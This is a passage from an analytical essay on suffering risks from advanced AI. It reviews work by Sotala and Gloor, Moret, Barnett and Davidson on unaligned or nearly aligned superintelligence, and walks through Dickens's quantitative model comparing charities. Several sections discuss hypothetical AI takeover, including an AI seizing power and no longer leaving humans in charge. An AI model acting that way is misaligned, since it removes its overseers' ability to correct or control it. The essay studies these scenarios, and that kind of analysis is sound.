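Sotala and Gloor describe several ways a superintelligence could cause suffering without wanting to. One is by creating suffering subroutines, parts of a larger computer system that can themselves suffer. A superintelligence might need huge numbers of worker robots and programs. Animals evolved pain because it guides behaviour, and pain may be the simplest way to do that. An AI that valued its workers only for their work might therefore build them to feel pain if that made them even slightly more useful.

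Such workers might feel very little happiness. The psychologist Barbara Fredrickson has suggested that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as fleeing from danger, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which build skills and relationships. An AI that supplied everything its workers needed might have no use for their joy, even if it found their fear useful.

Even an AI that cared about suffering might accept it to settle space sooner. Bostrom once estimated that every second of delay in settling space loses 10^14 potential lives. At that rate, spending a year designing robots that could not suffer would lose about 3 × 10^21 potential lives, so a classical utilitarian superintelligence might launch suffering robots without waiting.

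Simulations could also contain suffering minds. An AI might simulate people to study their psychology, or simulate the evolution of life to estimate how often intelligent species arise. If the simulations were detailed enough to produce conscious minds, they could repeat the suffering of wild animals many times over. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such minds "mind crime."

Sotala and Gloor discuss conflict in the form of extortion, with threats like the one Anthis imagines over territory in space. Extortion needs at least two powerful agents, so a single AI in complete control would have nobody to threaten unless it met another civilisation.

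None of these routes has a well-supported probability. The probabilities depend on which computations can suffer, and nobody knows how simple a mind can be and still suffer. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed, an AI would be less likely to create suffering by accident. A very capable engineer might also find ways to guide behaviour without pain. David Pearce has suggested that minds could be motivated by differences between degrees of bliss.

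A future without a superintelligence in charge also carries risks of suffering. If companies or states competed by running digital workers, and anxious workers produced more than happy ones, the companies or states that treated their workers kindly might lose. A superintelligence with compassionate goals could prevent both this and deliberate cruelty, which is why Sotala and Gloor call superintelligence a possible cure for astronomical suffering as well as a possible cause.

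### Whom an AI for humans might leave out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed giving a superintelligence the goal of doing what humans would agree they wanted if they knew more and had longer to think. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret objects that animals and digital minds would then matter only as much as humans cared about them.

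Moret compares this with an AI that followed only the considered wishes of men, or of the chief executive of the company that built it. Those wishes might take everyone else's interests into account, but few of the people left out would want to rely on that. Animals have even more reason to worry, because humans already cause them immense suffering for the sake of taste.

Non-humans are also easier to harm on a vast scale. Digital minds may be easy to copy. Humans would try to escape or end their suffering, whereas wild animals and digital minds could suffer for a very long time without anyone acting to prolong it. Pain is also harder to recognize in an insect or a program than in a human.

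Some people reply that human preferences already include concern for animals, and that this concern would grow if people had longer to think. Moret accepts that it might, but thinks the risk that it wouldn't is too large to ignore. Moret therefore proposes that the AI follow the considered wishes of all sentient beings, counting each new being's wishes as soon as it exists. Moret expects this to make it almost impossible for the AI to cause astronomical suffering, because no being wants to suffer immensely.

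That seems too confident. The AI would have to combine everyone's wishes, and if there were a billion happy beings for every miserable one, the wishes of the happy might prevail. The AI would also have to recognise which programs can suffer. Moret would include any being with a non-negligible chance of sentience, which makes the AI less likely to overlook sentient beings but makes its task much harder. The proposal would still probably lead to less suffering than an AI that followed only human wishes.

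An AI that took over and covered the Earth with factories and power plants would kill wild animals, ending both their suffering and their happiness. An AI that did most of its work elsewhere might leave them alone, and they would go on living and dying as before, but without the humans who might one day have helped them.

### Whether a civilisation of AIs would have value

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett (2024) questions whether total utilitarians should prefer a future shaped by human preferences to one shaped by unaligned AIs, whose preferences differ from ours. If satisfying preferences is what matters, it makes no difference whether they belong to humans or AIs. Technical alignment, the work of making AI systems share human preferences, would then be roughly neutral in value.

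Alignment would clearly matter more if it made conscious beings more likely, which it might do if aligned AIs are more likely to be conscious. Barnett replies that economic efficiency will mostly determine whether AI workers are conscious in either future, so both civilisations will use conscious workers if they are cheaper.

The other possible reason is that humans are more likely to want to create happy minds. Barnett notes that most humans are not utilitarians. AIs that learn from human writing would probably share many human moral concepts, and some might care about happiness more than humans do. There could also be far more AIs than humans. If alignment made a small human population extremely rich, a total utilitarian might prefer a much larger population of AIs that each had less.

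A commenter on Barnett's post expects most of the future's value to come from minds designed to be happy, as in the argument from extremes. Even two agents who wanted to create good experiences might disagree about which are best, and one's choice could easily be worth a hundredth as much by the other's standards. The commenter expects thoughtful humans to agree with one another more than with AIs, whose training may leave them with strange and specific goals.

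The altruists need not be a majority. Suppose 10 percent of resources belong to people who want to create as much happiness as possible, and the rest to people who mostly compete for status. The status-seekers might spend their money on land on Earth or the most beautiful stars, so the altruists could buy most of the computing power cheaply.

Barnett replies that happiness is just as valuable when someone creates it for selfish reasons, so an AI that gives itself intense pleasure adds as much value as an altruist who gives the same pleasure to someone else. The commenter doubts that AIs would create much happiness this way, because selfish agents have little reason to create more minds, and current training methods seem more likely to make AIs care about outcomes in the world than about their own experiences.

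Another commenter, Rohin, offers a simple model. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, and humans and AIs each hold some of them. At least one human holds Rohin's values, but we don't know whether any AI would. If each group holds 1,000 sets and divides its resources equally among them, humans spend a thousandth of their resources on what Rohin values. For AIs, the chance that his values are among the 1,000 is one in a thousand, so the expected share is a millionth.

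The model gives everyone, including people with suffering-focused views, a reason to prefer human control, since some humans share their values. But it assumes that values are equally likely to appear among AIs, and that no group spends resources on making things worse. Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering might therefore prefer a civilisation that ignored her values to one that spent a thousandth of its resources on them and half on filling space with life.

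Suffering also depends less on deliberate effort than happiness does, because most suffering is a side effect of something else. Barnett's point about efficiency is therefore strongest on suffering-focused views, unless aligned AIs would give up a little efficiency to use workers that don't suffer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect engineers to do this if they care even slightly about the workers.

### An AI or a dictator

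Humanity can also survive under a dictator. Davidson's (2025) rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, compares a takeover by AI with one by a person or small group using AI. Davidson leans towards thinking the AI takeover would be less bad.

The argument starts from how humans and AIs acquire their values. Evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers reward AI systems for appearing kind, honest and helpful, and can watch them far more closely than a society can watch its members. Davidson thought the AI systems of early 2025 lived up to human moral standards better than most people do.

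But an AI that seizes power is atypical because the attempt to make it safe has failed, and its values may have gone wrong too. Davidson thinks the failure of its values is less certain, since an AI could have learned to care about good outcomes without learning to leave humans in charge. Future AI systems may also get most of their training on automated tasks that reward success more than kindness.

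People who try to seize power are more likely than most people to be callous or self-obsessed, and some are vengeful or sadistic. Such a person might behave better once nobody could threaten them, or might spend centuries punishing enemies. Davidson thinks an AI is less likely to be malicious or to blunder into a disastrous conflict over threats.

Others have reached the opposite conclusion. In a discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter who had been at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent s-risks, recalled that various people had considered the question and decided that human takeover was probably better in expectation.

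The answer may depend on how much weight one gives to suffering. Davidson worries that an AI might waste much of the future on things that have no value to humans. A total utilitarian would consider that an enormous loss, but someone who gives suffering a very high weight would prefer a wasted galaxy to one that contains a dictator's victims. Malice is therefore a stronger reason to fear human takeover on suffering-focused views, though an AI without malice could still cause more suffering through its workers and simulations.

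### Values that are nearly right

An AI with nearly the right values might be worse than one with no interest in us. An AI that had learned most of what humans value would probably fill the universe with minds, and a mistake about how those minds should live could then affect all of them. People call this a near miss. An AI that only wanted paperclips would have no reason to fill the universe with minds for their own sake.

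Lukas Gloor gives the example of an AI that tries to create as many happy minds as possible but misunderstands happiness, and so creates many miserable ones. An AI could also learn the wrong human values. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause improper dreams, which they considered worse than the pain. Sotala and Gloor worry that a superintelligence could give too much weight to values like these, or to the human desire to punish.

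In the most extreme case, one small error could make an AI with a complete description of human values try to bring about the opposite of those values. An enemy could also extort a well-meaning AI by threatening to harm humans, which would not work on an AI that was indifferent to them.

An invented example shows how much a small chance of a near miss could matter. Suppose success leads to 10 units of suffering, takeover by an indifferent AI to 20 and a near miss to 1,000. Without further work on alignment, the chances are 20 percent for success, 79 percent for an indifferent AI and 1 percent for a near miss, so expected suffering is 2 + 15.8 + 10 = 27.8 units. If the work changes those chances to 60, 37 and 3 percent, expected suffering rises to 6 + 7.4 + 30 = 43.4 units. With success at 60 percent, the work reduces expected suffering only if the chance of a near miss is below about 1.4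 percent.

If a near miss led to only 100 units of suffering, the same work would lower expected suffering from 18.8 to 16.4 units. Gloor thinks most near misses would probably cause no more suffering than an ordinary takeover, and only especially unlucky ones would be far worse. That makes the danger smaller, but the unlucky cases can still account for most of the expected suffering.

The argument also assumes that AIs are indifferent to human values by default. Davidson and Barnett expect AI systems to pick up human concepts from their training. If AIs do, near misses could be common even without further alignment work, and better alignment work might prevent more of them than it caused.

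Some safety work is meant to prevent the worst mistakes. Developers could make AI systems easier to correct, so that people have time to notice a flaw. Yudkowsky suggests never giving an AI a complete description of human values, so that a reversed goal could not lead it to cause anything worse than death. Sotala and Gloor discuss giving an AI a simple backup goal in case its main goal fails a safety check. They warn against using suffering reduction as the backup goal, because other superintelligences could then extort the AI by threatening to create suffering.

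### A suffering-focused case for alignment

Gloor argues that people with suffering-focused views should probably support work on AI alignment even if they have little interest in preventing extinction from other causes. He means people who consider preventing extreme suffering perhaps 100 or 1,000 times as important as creating the greatest happiness. Extinction from a pandemic would probably leave space unsettled, so preventing it makes astronomical suffering more likely, whereas preventing an AI takeover mostly changes who settles space.

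His case has four main premises.

1. An unaligned superintelligence would probably settle space, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources.
2. It would probably create minds that suffer, because some of them would be useful and it would have no reason to spare them.
3. An aligned superintelligence would care about suffering and give up some efficiency to avoid it.
4. Near misses and the other dangers of alignment would not cause more suffering than it prevented.

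The first premise is plausible for an AI with ambitious, open-ended goals. An AI whose only goal was to finish a limited task might stop once the task was done, but it would also have less reason to take over.

The second premise is much less certain, because it requires both that computers can suffer and that suffering is useful. Gloor thinks even a 5 percent chance that digital minds can suffer would make the danger serious, given how many there could be. However, if digital minds cannot suffer, the AI might create no suffering at all, while human settlers might still bring animals with them. The possibility of digital suffering alone therefore doesn't show that takeover is worse. In the earlier example, with 10 units of suffering under AI that serves humans and 30 in a takeover that produces minds, takeover is worse for someone who counts only suffering if the chance that it produces minds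 is above a third.

Moret's argument challenges the third premise. An AI can be perfectly aligned with people who care little about insects or simulated characters. Gloor concedes that humans value sentient life more than a random AI would, and might therefore create more of it and overlook some of its suffering. An aligned AI could run painful nature simulations because people found them beautiful, which an indifferent AI would not do. The premise is strongest for AI that cares about all sentient beings. For AI that serves only humans, it depends on whether people's concern for other minds would prevent more suffering than their wish for more life would create.

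Gloor is least confident about the fourth premise. He thinks that, from a suffering-focused point of view, alignment work is roughly neutral or slightly positive if it pays little attention to the worst outcomes, and strongly positive if it takes care to avoid them. Total utilitarians who expect humans to create more happiness than AIs have a much simpler reason to support alignment, because they also count the happiness a takeover could prevent.

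## Michael Dickens's quantitative model, step by step

In *A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection* (2016), the effective altruism writer Michael Dickens put numbers on many of the possibilities above to decide where to donate. His spreadsheet compares charities that help the global poor, campaign for animals or try to make AI safe, and it includes their effects on the far future.

The model gives suffering and happiness equal weight (a suffering weight of 1), so it isn't suffering-focused. It measures both in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health, and subtracts suffering from happiness. Because it estimates several sources of happiness and suffering separately, we can change the weight and see how the result changes.

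A year earlier, in *On values spreading*, Dickens (2015) had named reducing extinction risk and spreading good values as the two main ways to shape the far future. He used "extinction" broadly to mean any event that leaves civilisation unable to achieve very good outcomes, even if people survive.

At that time he compared charities partly by intuition. He thought $1 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety, did about as much good as $5 to The Humane League, an animal charity, or $10 to the Against Malaria Foundation. Then he saw estimates suggesting that campaigns to get companies to stop caging hens were ten times as effective as the animal charities he had rated. His ratios now implied that these campaigns were better than AI safety work. He didn't believe this, so he looked for a more systematic method.

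### Ranges instead of single numbers

For most inputs, Dickens gives a range that he thinks has an 80 percent chance of containing the true value. The model turns each range into a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. Dickens chose this shape because his guesses are more likely to be wrong by some factor than by some fixed amount. For example, if he estimates 100, the true value is about as likely to be 200 as 50.

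The middle of such a range is the square root of the product of its two ends. For a range of 200 to 10,000, that is √(200 × 10,000), or about 1,400. The spread, σ, is log₁₀(10,000/200)/2.56, or about 0.66 orders of magnitude, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. When the model multiplies independent inputs, it multiplies their midpoints and adds the squares of their spreads, so a product of many uncertain inputs is far more uncertain than any one of them.

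### Five possible futures

The spreadsheet includes five main possibilities for a surviving civilisation.

| Future | Probability in the original spreadsheet | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 20% | Nobody settles other solar systems |
| Biological settlement | 40% | About 10^11 humans per star, perhaps with farmed and wild animals |
| Computer minds | Up to 34%, if the five add up to 100% | Minds about as happy as wealthy people today |
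| Hedonium | 5% | 1,000 units of happiness for the energy that one human brain uses |
| Dolorium | 1% | 1,000 units of suffering for the same energy |

Biological settlement has a large negative expected value on Dickens's draft inputs, even if happiness and suffering count equally. He guessed that each settled solar system might have between 10^16 and 10^20 wild animals. That count discounts insects, because he thought there was only about a 10 percent chance that they can feel and that, if they can, each matters a tenth as much as a more complex animal. For simplicity, he valued a year of a wild animal's life at −1 QALY. He put the chance that settlers would spread wild animals at 40 percent. Even with the lowest number of animals, the expected loss is 0.4 × 10^16, or 4 × 10^15, QALYs per star every year. To offset this, each of the star's 10^11 humans would have to gain 40,000 QALYs a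 year.

The estimate for the future as a whole is still positive because computers could support far more minds than there would be wild animals. Dickens's range for the number of suffering simulated minds alone, 2 × 10^45 to 4 × 10^48, is entirely above his range for wild animals, 3 × 10^39 to 4 × 10^44, and he expected happy computer minds to far outnumber suffering ones. The conclusion that survival is good therefore depends on computers being able to support happy minds. Someone who doubts this but accepts his other draft inputs should expect settlement to be a disaster.

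### How animal advocacy could affect the far future

Dickens's model of animal advocacy assumes that campaigns against factory farming could make people care more about other minds, and that some of this concern would last. For each group of beings, the draft formula is

value per dollar = P × b × N × q / (F × k),

where P is the probability that the group exists in the far future, b is how much ending factory farming through advocacy would raise the probability that society cares about the group, N is the size of the group and q is the number of QALYs gained by preventing one year of such a life. F is the number of animals on factory farms today, about 10^10, and k is the cost of sparing one of them. The formula assumes that sparing one ten-billionth of the animals achieves one ten-billionth of the change in values.

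| Group | P | b | N | QALYs per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmed animals | 20% | 50% | 2 × 10^33 to 5 × 10^37 | 4 × 10^20 to 10^25 |
| Wild animals | 40% | 10% | 3 × 10^39 to 4 × 10^44 | 7 × 10^26 to 10^32 |
| Suffering simulations | 10% among computer minds | 1% | 2 × 10^45 to 4 × 10^48 | 2 × 10^31 to 4 × 10^35 |

The last figure for simulations averages two cases. In a civilisation of computer minds, Dickens gave a 10 percent chance that anyone would create suffering simulations, which would then make up 1 to 10 percent of all minds. In a biological civilisation, he gave a 50 percent chance that anyone would create them, in which case there would be a tenth as many simulations as wild animals.

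These figures are very rough. The midpoints of the listed inputs give totals tens or hundreds of times larger than the printed results, though the groups stay in the same order. The uncertainty about b matters more, because computer programs account for nearly all of the estimated benefit of helping chickens. No study has measured whether someone who stops eating chicken becomes more likely to care about a computer program. Simulations rank first, despite having the lowest b, because there could be so many of them.

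### The AI safety formula

Dickens's draft estimate for AI safety starts from the effect of adding one researcher.

- *a*, the probability that AI causes extinction, is about 10 percent.
- *b*, the number of AI safety researchers when human-level AI arrives, is 200 to 10,000.
- *c*, the number of researchers that the field eventually gains when one joins, is 0.5 to 3, because a newcomer might displace others or attract them.
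- *d*, the share of bad scenarios that doubling the research would prevent, is 10 to 70 percent.
- *e* is the value of the far future in QALYs.
- *f*, the cost of a researcher, is $70,000 to $150,000.

The value per dollar is then

a × c × d × e / (b × f).

One researcher is 1/b of a doubling, so adding one prevents roughly c × d/b of the extinction risk. Using the middle of each range, this lowers the probability of extinction by 0.1 × 1.22 × 0.26/1,414, or about 2.3 × 10^−5. Dividing by a cost of about $102,000 gives a reduction of 2.2 × 10^−10 per dollar, or about one in 4.5 billion.

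Every term in the formula except e is positive, so better evidence about researchers or their salaries can change the size of the answer but not its sign. A dollar does about 2.2 × 10^36 QALYs of good if the far future is worth 10^46 QALYs, and the same amount of harm if it is worth −10^46. On this model, anyone who thinks the future has negative value should consider successful AI safety work harmful, and more harmful the more effective it is.

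Dickens based the 10 percent on a survey of experts whose median estimate was 5 percent. He read twelve answers off a graph, dropped one that was zero, and got a geometric mean of 6.5 percent, which he raised to 10 because he thinks people are usually too optimistic. His estimate for d was much less reliable. He started with a range of 5 to 50 percent, asked an acquaintance, who gave 20 to 95 percent, and roughly averaged the two.

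He also tried a second method, which replaced b, c and d with the total amount of research needed to prevent nearly all AI catastrophes. He guessed this was between a million and a billion hours. If a researcher works 2,000 hours a year, a year of work lowers the probability of extinction by about 0.1 × 2,000/(3.2 × 10^7), or 6.3 × 10^−6. This is within a factor of four of the first result, which made him more confident. But both methods depend on guesses about how hard an unsolved problem is, and both use the same 10 percent and the same value for the future, so their agreement is no evidence that e is positive.

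### How the prior shrinks an estimate

Without a correction, effects on the far future would outweigh almost everything else in the model. In an early version, the midpoint of the estimate for AI safety was about 10^42 times as cost-effective as giving money to very poor people through the charity GiveDirectly. Dickens didn't take that number at face value, because a calculation this uncertain could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

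He therefore started with a prior, a distribution of how effective he expected a typical intervention to be before estimating a specific one. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the estimate to give a posterior, which falls between the two. The more uncertain the estimate, the closer the posterior stays to the prior.

If the prior has a median of 1, meaning that half of comparable interventions are better than GiveDirectly, the early version's results follow from a simple formula,

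log₁₀(posterior) = log₁₀(estimate) × σ_prior² / (σ_prior² + σ_estimate²).

Dickens's early version used a prior spread of one order of magnitude.

| Intervention | Estimate, with GiveDirectly as 1 | Spread of the estimate | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria Foundation | 11 | 0.5 | 6.8 |
| Cage-free campaigns | 22,000 | 1 | 148 |
| Cage-free campaigns, less certain | 22,000 | 1.5 | 21.7 |
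| AI safety | About 10^42 | About 2.6 | 342,000 |

The cage-free estimate is exactly as uncertain as the prior, so the formula halves its orders of magnitude, from about 4.3 to 2.2. The AI safety estimate is so uncertain that the formula keeps only about an eighth of its 42 orders of magnitude.

The finished model is more complicated. It calculates the mean of the posterior by summing over possible values up to about 10^75, in steps that grow larger. It usually assumes a narrower prior, with a spread of 0.5 orders of magnitude. Dickens considered other shapes for the prior and thought a Pareto distribution was the next most plausible. A Pareto prior makes very large effects less surprising, so it would favour interventions with high but uncertain estimates.

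A critic in the discussion of *A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection* argued that the prior contains very strong factual claims about how unlikely large effects are, and that the model includes no test of these claims against evidence. This matters because the prior removes more than 36 of the 42 orders of magnitude from the early AI safety estimate. Some correction is clearly necessary, but nobody knows the right shape for a distribution that has to cover both malaria nets and efforts that could affect whole galaxies.

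### The results

Using his best guesses in May 2016, Dickens found that animal advocacy was about 20,000 times as good as GiveDirectly's direct effects, and AI safety about 10,000 times as good. The comparison leaves out GiveDirectly's effects on the far future, which he used the model to estimate at about 1,000 times its direct effects.

The ranking surprised him. Before he applied the prior, the estimate for AI safety was about 100 times the estimate for advocacy, but it was much more uncertain, so the prior reduced it by more. He had to widen the prior to three orders of magnitude before AI safety ranked higher, and he considered that far too wide.

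His choice of priors accounts for much of the size of the results. He set the median at 10 for animal advocacy and at 100 for effects on the far future. With every median set to 1, the result for advocacy fell from 20,000 to 240 and the result for AI safety from 10,000 to 119. Advocacy was still about twice as good as AI safety, but both results were more than 80 times smaller.

Dickens also estimated the value of persuading AI researchers to care about animals, in the hope that a powerful AI would then care about them too. In his first estimate, this was 100,000 times as good as GiveDirectly's direct effects, well ahead of everything else, and the result looked robust to several changes in the prior. On 6 June 2016 he announced that a simple arithmetic error in the spreadsheet had put the estimate off by several orders of magnitude. After the correction, persuading AI researchers looked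 slightly worse than AI safety research.

#### What happens if hedonium isn't good

Either of two further changes reverses the ranking of advocacy and AI safety. AI safety looks about three times as good as The Humane League's work if animal advocacy does not make hedonium more likely, and about twice as good if it does but hedonium isn't good.

This happens because reducing animal suffering is only part of advocacy's value in the model. Dickens had added a small chance that advocacy would make extremely good futures more likely by helping people accept that very different kinds of minds matter. Hedonium is so valuable in the model that even this small chance adds a great deal. If AI safety stays at 119 and becomes three times as good as advocacy, advocacy must have fallen from 240 to about 40.

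Denying that hedonium is good removes the same benefit from advocacy, but it also makes AI safety less valuable, because a surviving civilisation might have created hedonium. AI safety's value relative to advocacy therefore rises less than when only advocacy loses value.

The case for advocacy in this model thus depends heavily on creating happiness, although advocates usually want to reduce suffering. Someone who thinks creating happy minds has no value should ignore the hedonium benefit, but they should also reject the model's reason for valuing AI safety, which is that survival allows so many happy minds to exist. They therefore can't use the twofold advantage of AI safety without recalculating it.

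### The criticism of the inputs

A commenter called Carl, almost certainly Carl Shulman, gave the most detailed criticism. He went through the spreadsheet line by line, and Dickens agreed with most of his points and promised to change the inputs. The figures of 20,000 and 10,000 come from the original inputs.

One mistake was that the spreadsheet valued hedonium too low relative to insects. It gave an insect's welfare a magnitude of 4 units, multiplied by 0.01 for limited sentience, or 0.04 units. It gave hedonium 1,000 units for the energy that a human brain uses. Based on neuron counts, the same energy could run roughly a million insects, whose welfare would total 40,000 units if they were happy. Hedonium is by definition the most efficient way to produce happiness, so it cannot be 40 times less efficient than happy insects.

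Carl also thought the biological scenario left far too much energy unused. Life on Earth captures far less than a millionth of the Sun's output. A civilisation that used even a tiny fraction of the rest for computing would have more computer minds than the spreadsheet had humans and animals. But the model treated biological and computer civilisations as separate possibilities and gave no probability to a mixture. Dickens first replied that nobody could be much more than 90 percent sure that biological beings would disappear. He agreed with Carl after Carl explained that he was objecting to the missing mixture.

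If computer minds are mostly happy, this objection makes the future look better, because the wild animals in the biological scenario matter less by comparison. Several of Carl's other comments also support optimism. He found a 30 percent chance of galaxies with factory farms "bizarrely high", since a very advanced civilisation could make food more cheaply without animals. He noted that the spreadsheet gave no probability to large numbers of happy pets or to ecosystems engineered to contain less pain. He also asked why minds that need not suffer from hunger, illness or fatigue would be no happier than wealthy people today.

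In Dickens's model, hedonium and dolorium consisted of enormous numbers of tiny minds, and he assumed that greater concern for such minds would mostly prevent dolorium. Carl replied that people who didn't care about tiny minds would have no reason to torture them either. Someone who wanted to make the world as bad as possible could do so more efficiently if they thought tiny minds mattered. Advocacy for tiny minds might therefore raise the chances of both hedonium and dolorium.

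#### The probability of dolorium

In the original spreadsheet, dolorium was a fifth as likely as hedonium. Carl thought far fewer people would want dolorium than that ratio implied. Dickens agreed and cut it from 1/5 to 1/50. If the probability of hedonium stayed at 5 percent, the probability of dolorium fell from 1 percent to 0.1 percent.

He still thought an AI might produce dolorium if its goals were reversed by mistake, or might do so unintentionally if people built it for a purpose such as conquering other countries. He considered both possibilities remote.

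The new ratio is close to the 40 to 1 that Brauner and Grosse-Holz later guessed for resources spent on good and bad aims. Neither figure comes from data, and Dickens changed his from 5 to 50 after a single exchange of comments. The revision matters little to a total utilitarian, for whom the future is positive either way, but it can change the result from negative to positive for someone who gives suffering ten times the weight of happiness.

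### Giving suffering more weight

Dickens did not vary the suffering weight. The calculations below apply different weights to his inputs, which he described as rough first attempts, and the results are no more reliable than those inputs.

The simplest case contains only ordinary computer minds. Dickens gave a 10 percent chance that 1 to 10 percent of them would suffer. If the total number of minds is the same either way, the expected share of suffering minds is between 0.1 and 1 percent, or 99 to 999 expected happy minds for each suffering one. If the suffering is as intense as the happiness, the break-even weight is therefore between about 100 and 1,000.

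If each suffering mind suffers ten times as intensely as each happy mind enjoys itself, the range falls to about 10 to 100. If it suffers a hundred times as intensely, the range falls to about 1 to 10. In that case, someone with a suffering weight of 10 should think that even this mostly happy civilisation is no better than an empty universe, and probably worse.

Adding hedonium and dolorium changes the result completely. In this calculation, every future uses the same amount of energy, an ordinary computer mind has a welfare of 1 unit for the energy a human brain uses, and 0.3 percent of computer minds are expected to suffer. A future of computer minds has a probability of 34 percent. For the same energy, hedonium produces 1,000 units of happiness and dolorium produces 1,000 units of suffering. The calculation leaves out biological life because it would contain comparatively few minds.

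| Assumptions | Expected happiness | Expected suffering | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computer minds only | 0.339 | 0.001 | About 330 |
| With 5% hedonium and 1% dolorium | 50.3 | 10.0 | 5 |
| With 5% hedonium and 0.1% dolorium | 50.3 | 1.0 | 50 |
| With 5% hedonium and 0.1% dolorium, but hedonium has no value | 0.339 | 1.0 | 0.34 |

Dickens's change to dolorium raises the break-even weight from 5 to 50. At a weight of 10, it raises the value of survival from about −50 (50.3 − 100) to about +40 (50.3 − 10). The share of ordinary computer minds that suffer hardly matters once hedonium and dolorium are included.

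The last row is the most worrying for an optimist because, with these inputs, someone who sees no value in mindless pleasure should consider survival bad even if they give happiness and suffering equal weight everywhere else. When Dickens tested the assumption that hedonium is not good, AI safety still looked better than advocacy. But he reported only how the charities compared, not how much happiness and suffering each future contained, and his inputs for ordinary minds may have been higher than the 1 unit assumed here.

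Carl argued that hedonium would be far more efficient than the spreadsheet assumed. If he is right and dolorium is equally efficient, the break-even weight would stay near 50. If dolorium's efficiency alone rose tenfold, the break-even weight would fall to about 5.

A higher suffering weight also makes AI safety less valuable, and eventually harmful, while making the part of advocacy that prevents suffering more valuable. But if advocacy makes hedonium and dolorium more likely in equal proportion, as Carl's point about small minds suggests it might, that effect also becomes negative at a weight of about 50.

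A lexical view requires no such calculation if the suffering simulations or dolorium would pass its threshold. A 10 percent chance of suffering simulations is far too large to dismiss.

#### Extinction later on

A reader objected that the original model ignored the possibility that humanity would survive the present dangers but go extinct long afterward. As an example, they assumed the same risk of extinction each time the length of the future grows tenfold. If that risk is 10 percent, a given year in the next 10^11 years has on average about a 30 percent chance of still containing humans or their descendants. If it is 50 percent, the average falls to about 0.07 percent.

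Dickens replied that extinction should become less likely as people settle more planets. He also thought that even a 90 percent chance of extinction over the next 10^10 years would make little difference, because the prior shrinks a future worth 10^54 QALYs to almost the same value as one worth 10^55. The omission affects the size of the result more than its sign. If later extinction removes equal shares of happiness and suffering, the break-even weight does not change.

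### Why the model struggles with a negative future

A log-normal distribution contains only positive numbers, but the value of the far future might be negative. Dickens dealt with this by treating happiness X and suffering Y as two positive quantities and subtracting their means,

E[X − Y] = E[X] − E[Y].

He then treated X and Y as independent, so their variances add, and approximated the difference by a log-normal distribution with the same mean and variance. He admitted that independence was questionable, because a civilisation that settles more planets could have more of both happiness and suffering. If the two rise together, the true variance of the difference is smaller and the prior should shrink the result less.

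The approximation works tolerably when suffering is small compared with happiness, but not when they are close. In the earlier example with three possible futures, the mean total is 47.6 and the standard deviation is about 55, with a 10 percent chance that the total is negative. A log-normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation has a median of about 31 and no probability below zero. The chance of a bad future therefore affects the model only through the mean and standard deviation.

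With a suffering weight of 10, the mean is −46.9, and no log-normal distribution has a negative mean. Someone could reverse the signs and estimate how much harm survival does, but they would need to know beforehand that the answer was negative.

Because of the prior, the posterior falls much less than the value of survival as the suffering weight approaches break-even. In the third case in the table of break-even weights, raising the suffering weight from 1 to 49 reduces the value of survival by about 97 percent. If we apply the early version's prior and keep the spread the same, the posterior for AI safety falls by only about 38 percent, so AI safety still looks enormously valuable just before the true expected value becomes negative. If the spread grows as the mean approaches zero, the posterior depends more and more on the prior, which is always positive.

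Dickens suggested replacing the prior with a two-sided log-normal distribution, made up of the original and its mirror image below zero. He expected this to change little, since it would only halve the prior probability of each positive value. That is right for ranking interventions that everyone agrees are beneficial. If the estimate allows only positive values, the halving cancels out and the posterior does not change. Determining whether preventing extinction is good would require a prior and an estimate that both allow negative values.

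### What AI extinction would leave behind

The AI safety formula multiplies a reduction in the probability of extinction by the full value of the far future. This assumes that if AI causes extinction, whatever comes afterwards has no value, positive or negative. If AI minds or animals would remain, their value has to be subtracted, as with any other replacement for humanity. The formula would then become

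a × c × d × (e_human − e_AI) / (b × f).

The sign of the far future's value therefore decides the answer only under Dickens's simplifying assumption.

His own ethical views do not require that assumption. In his reply about later extinction, Dickens said that human extinction was not bad in itself and that the survival of another intelligent and benevolent species would be good too. He also allowed that life on Earth might so far have contained more suffering than happiness, but the formula does not account for either possibility.

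The model counts dolorium as one of the futures that humanity might reach by surviving, but Dickens thought it would most likely come from an AI with reversed or malevolent goals. If AI safety work prevents such an AI, the dolorium it averts should count in its favor rather than against it. In the third case, moving all the dolorium out of the human future would raise the break-even weight from about 50 to about 50,000.

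That would go too far if the reversed goals were a near miss, because safety work could then make dolorium more likely. In that case, the break-even weight might be below 50. The spreadsheet assigns dolorium the same probability whether or not the safety research succeeds, so it cannot be used to distinguish these cases.

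## Deciding under uncertainty about ethics and the future

Many people are unsure whether suffering should count for more than happiness and, if so, how much more. In the invented example with three futures, survival is worth 47.6 units at a suffering weight of 1 and −46.9 at a weight of 10. Someone who finds both weights plausible still has to decide whether to want humanity to survive.

### Averaging over moral views

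In *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, Rozendal (2019) explains what is wrong with simply following the view that seems most likely to be correct. In an example based on one by the philosopher William MacAskill, Jenny has three options and a credence, or degree of belief, of 51 percent in one moral theory and 49 percent in another.

| Option | Value on the first theory | Value on the second theory | Average weighted by credence |
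|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −100 | 2 |
| B | −100 | 100 | −2 |
| C | 99 | 99 | 99 |

If Jenny follows the more likely theory, she chooses A, which gains her one point over C but carries a 49 percent risk of doing something horrific. The weighted average, called expected moral value, avoids this by accounting for how much is at stake on each theory. It treats uncertainty about ethics the way expected value treats uncertainty about facts.

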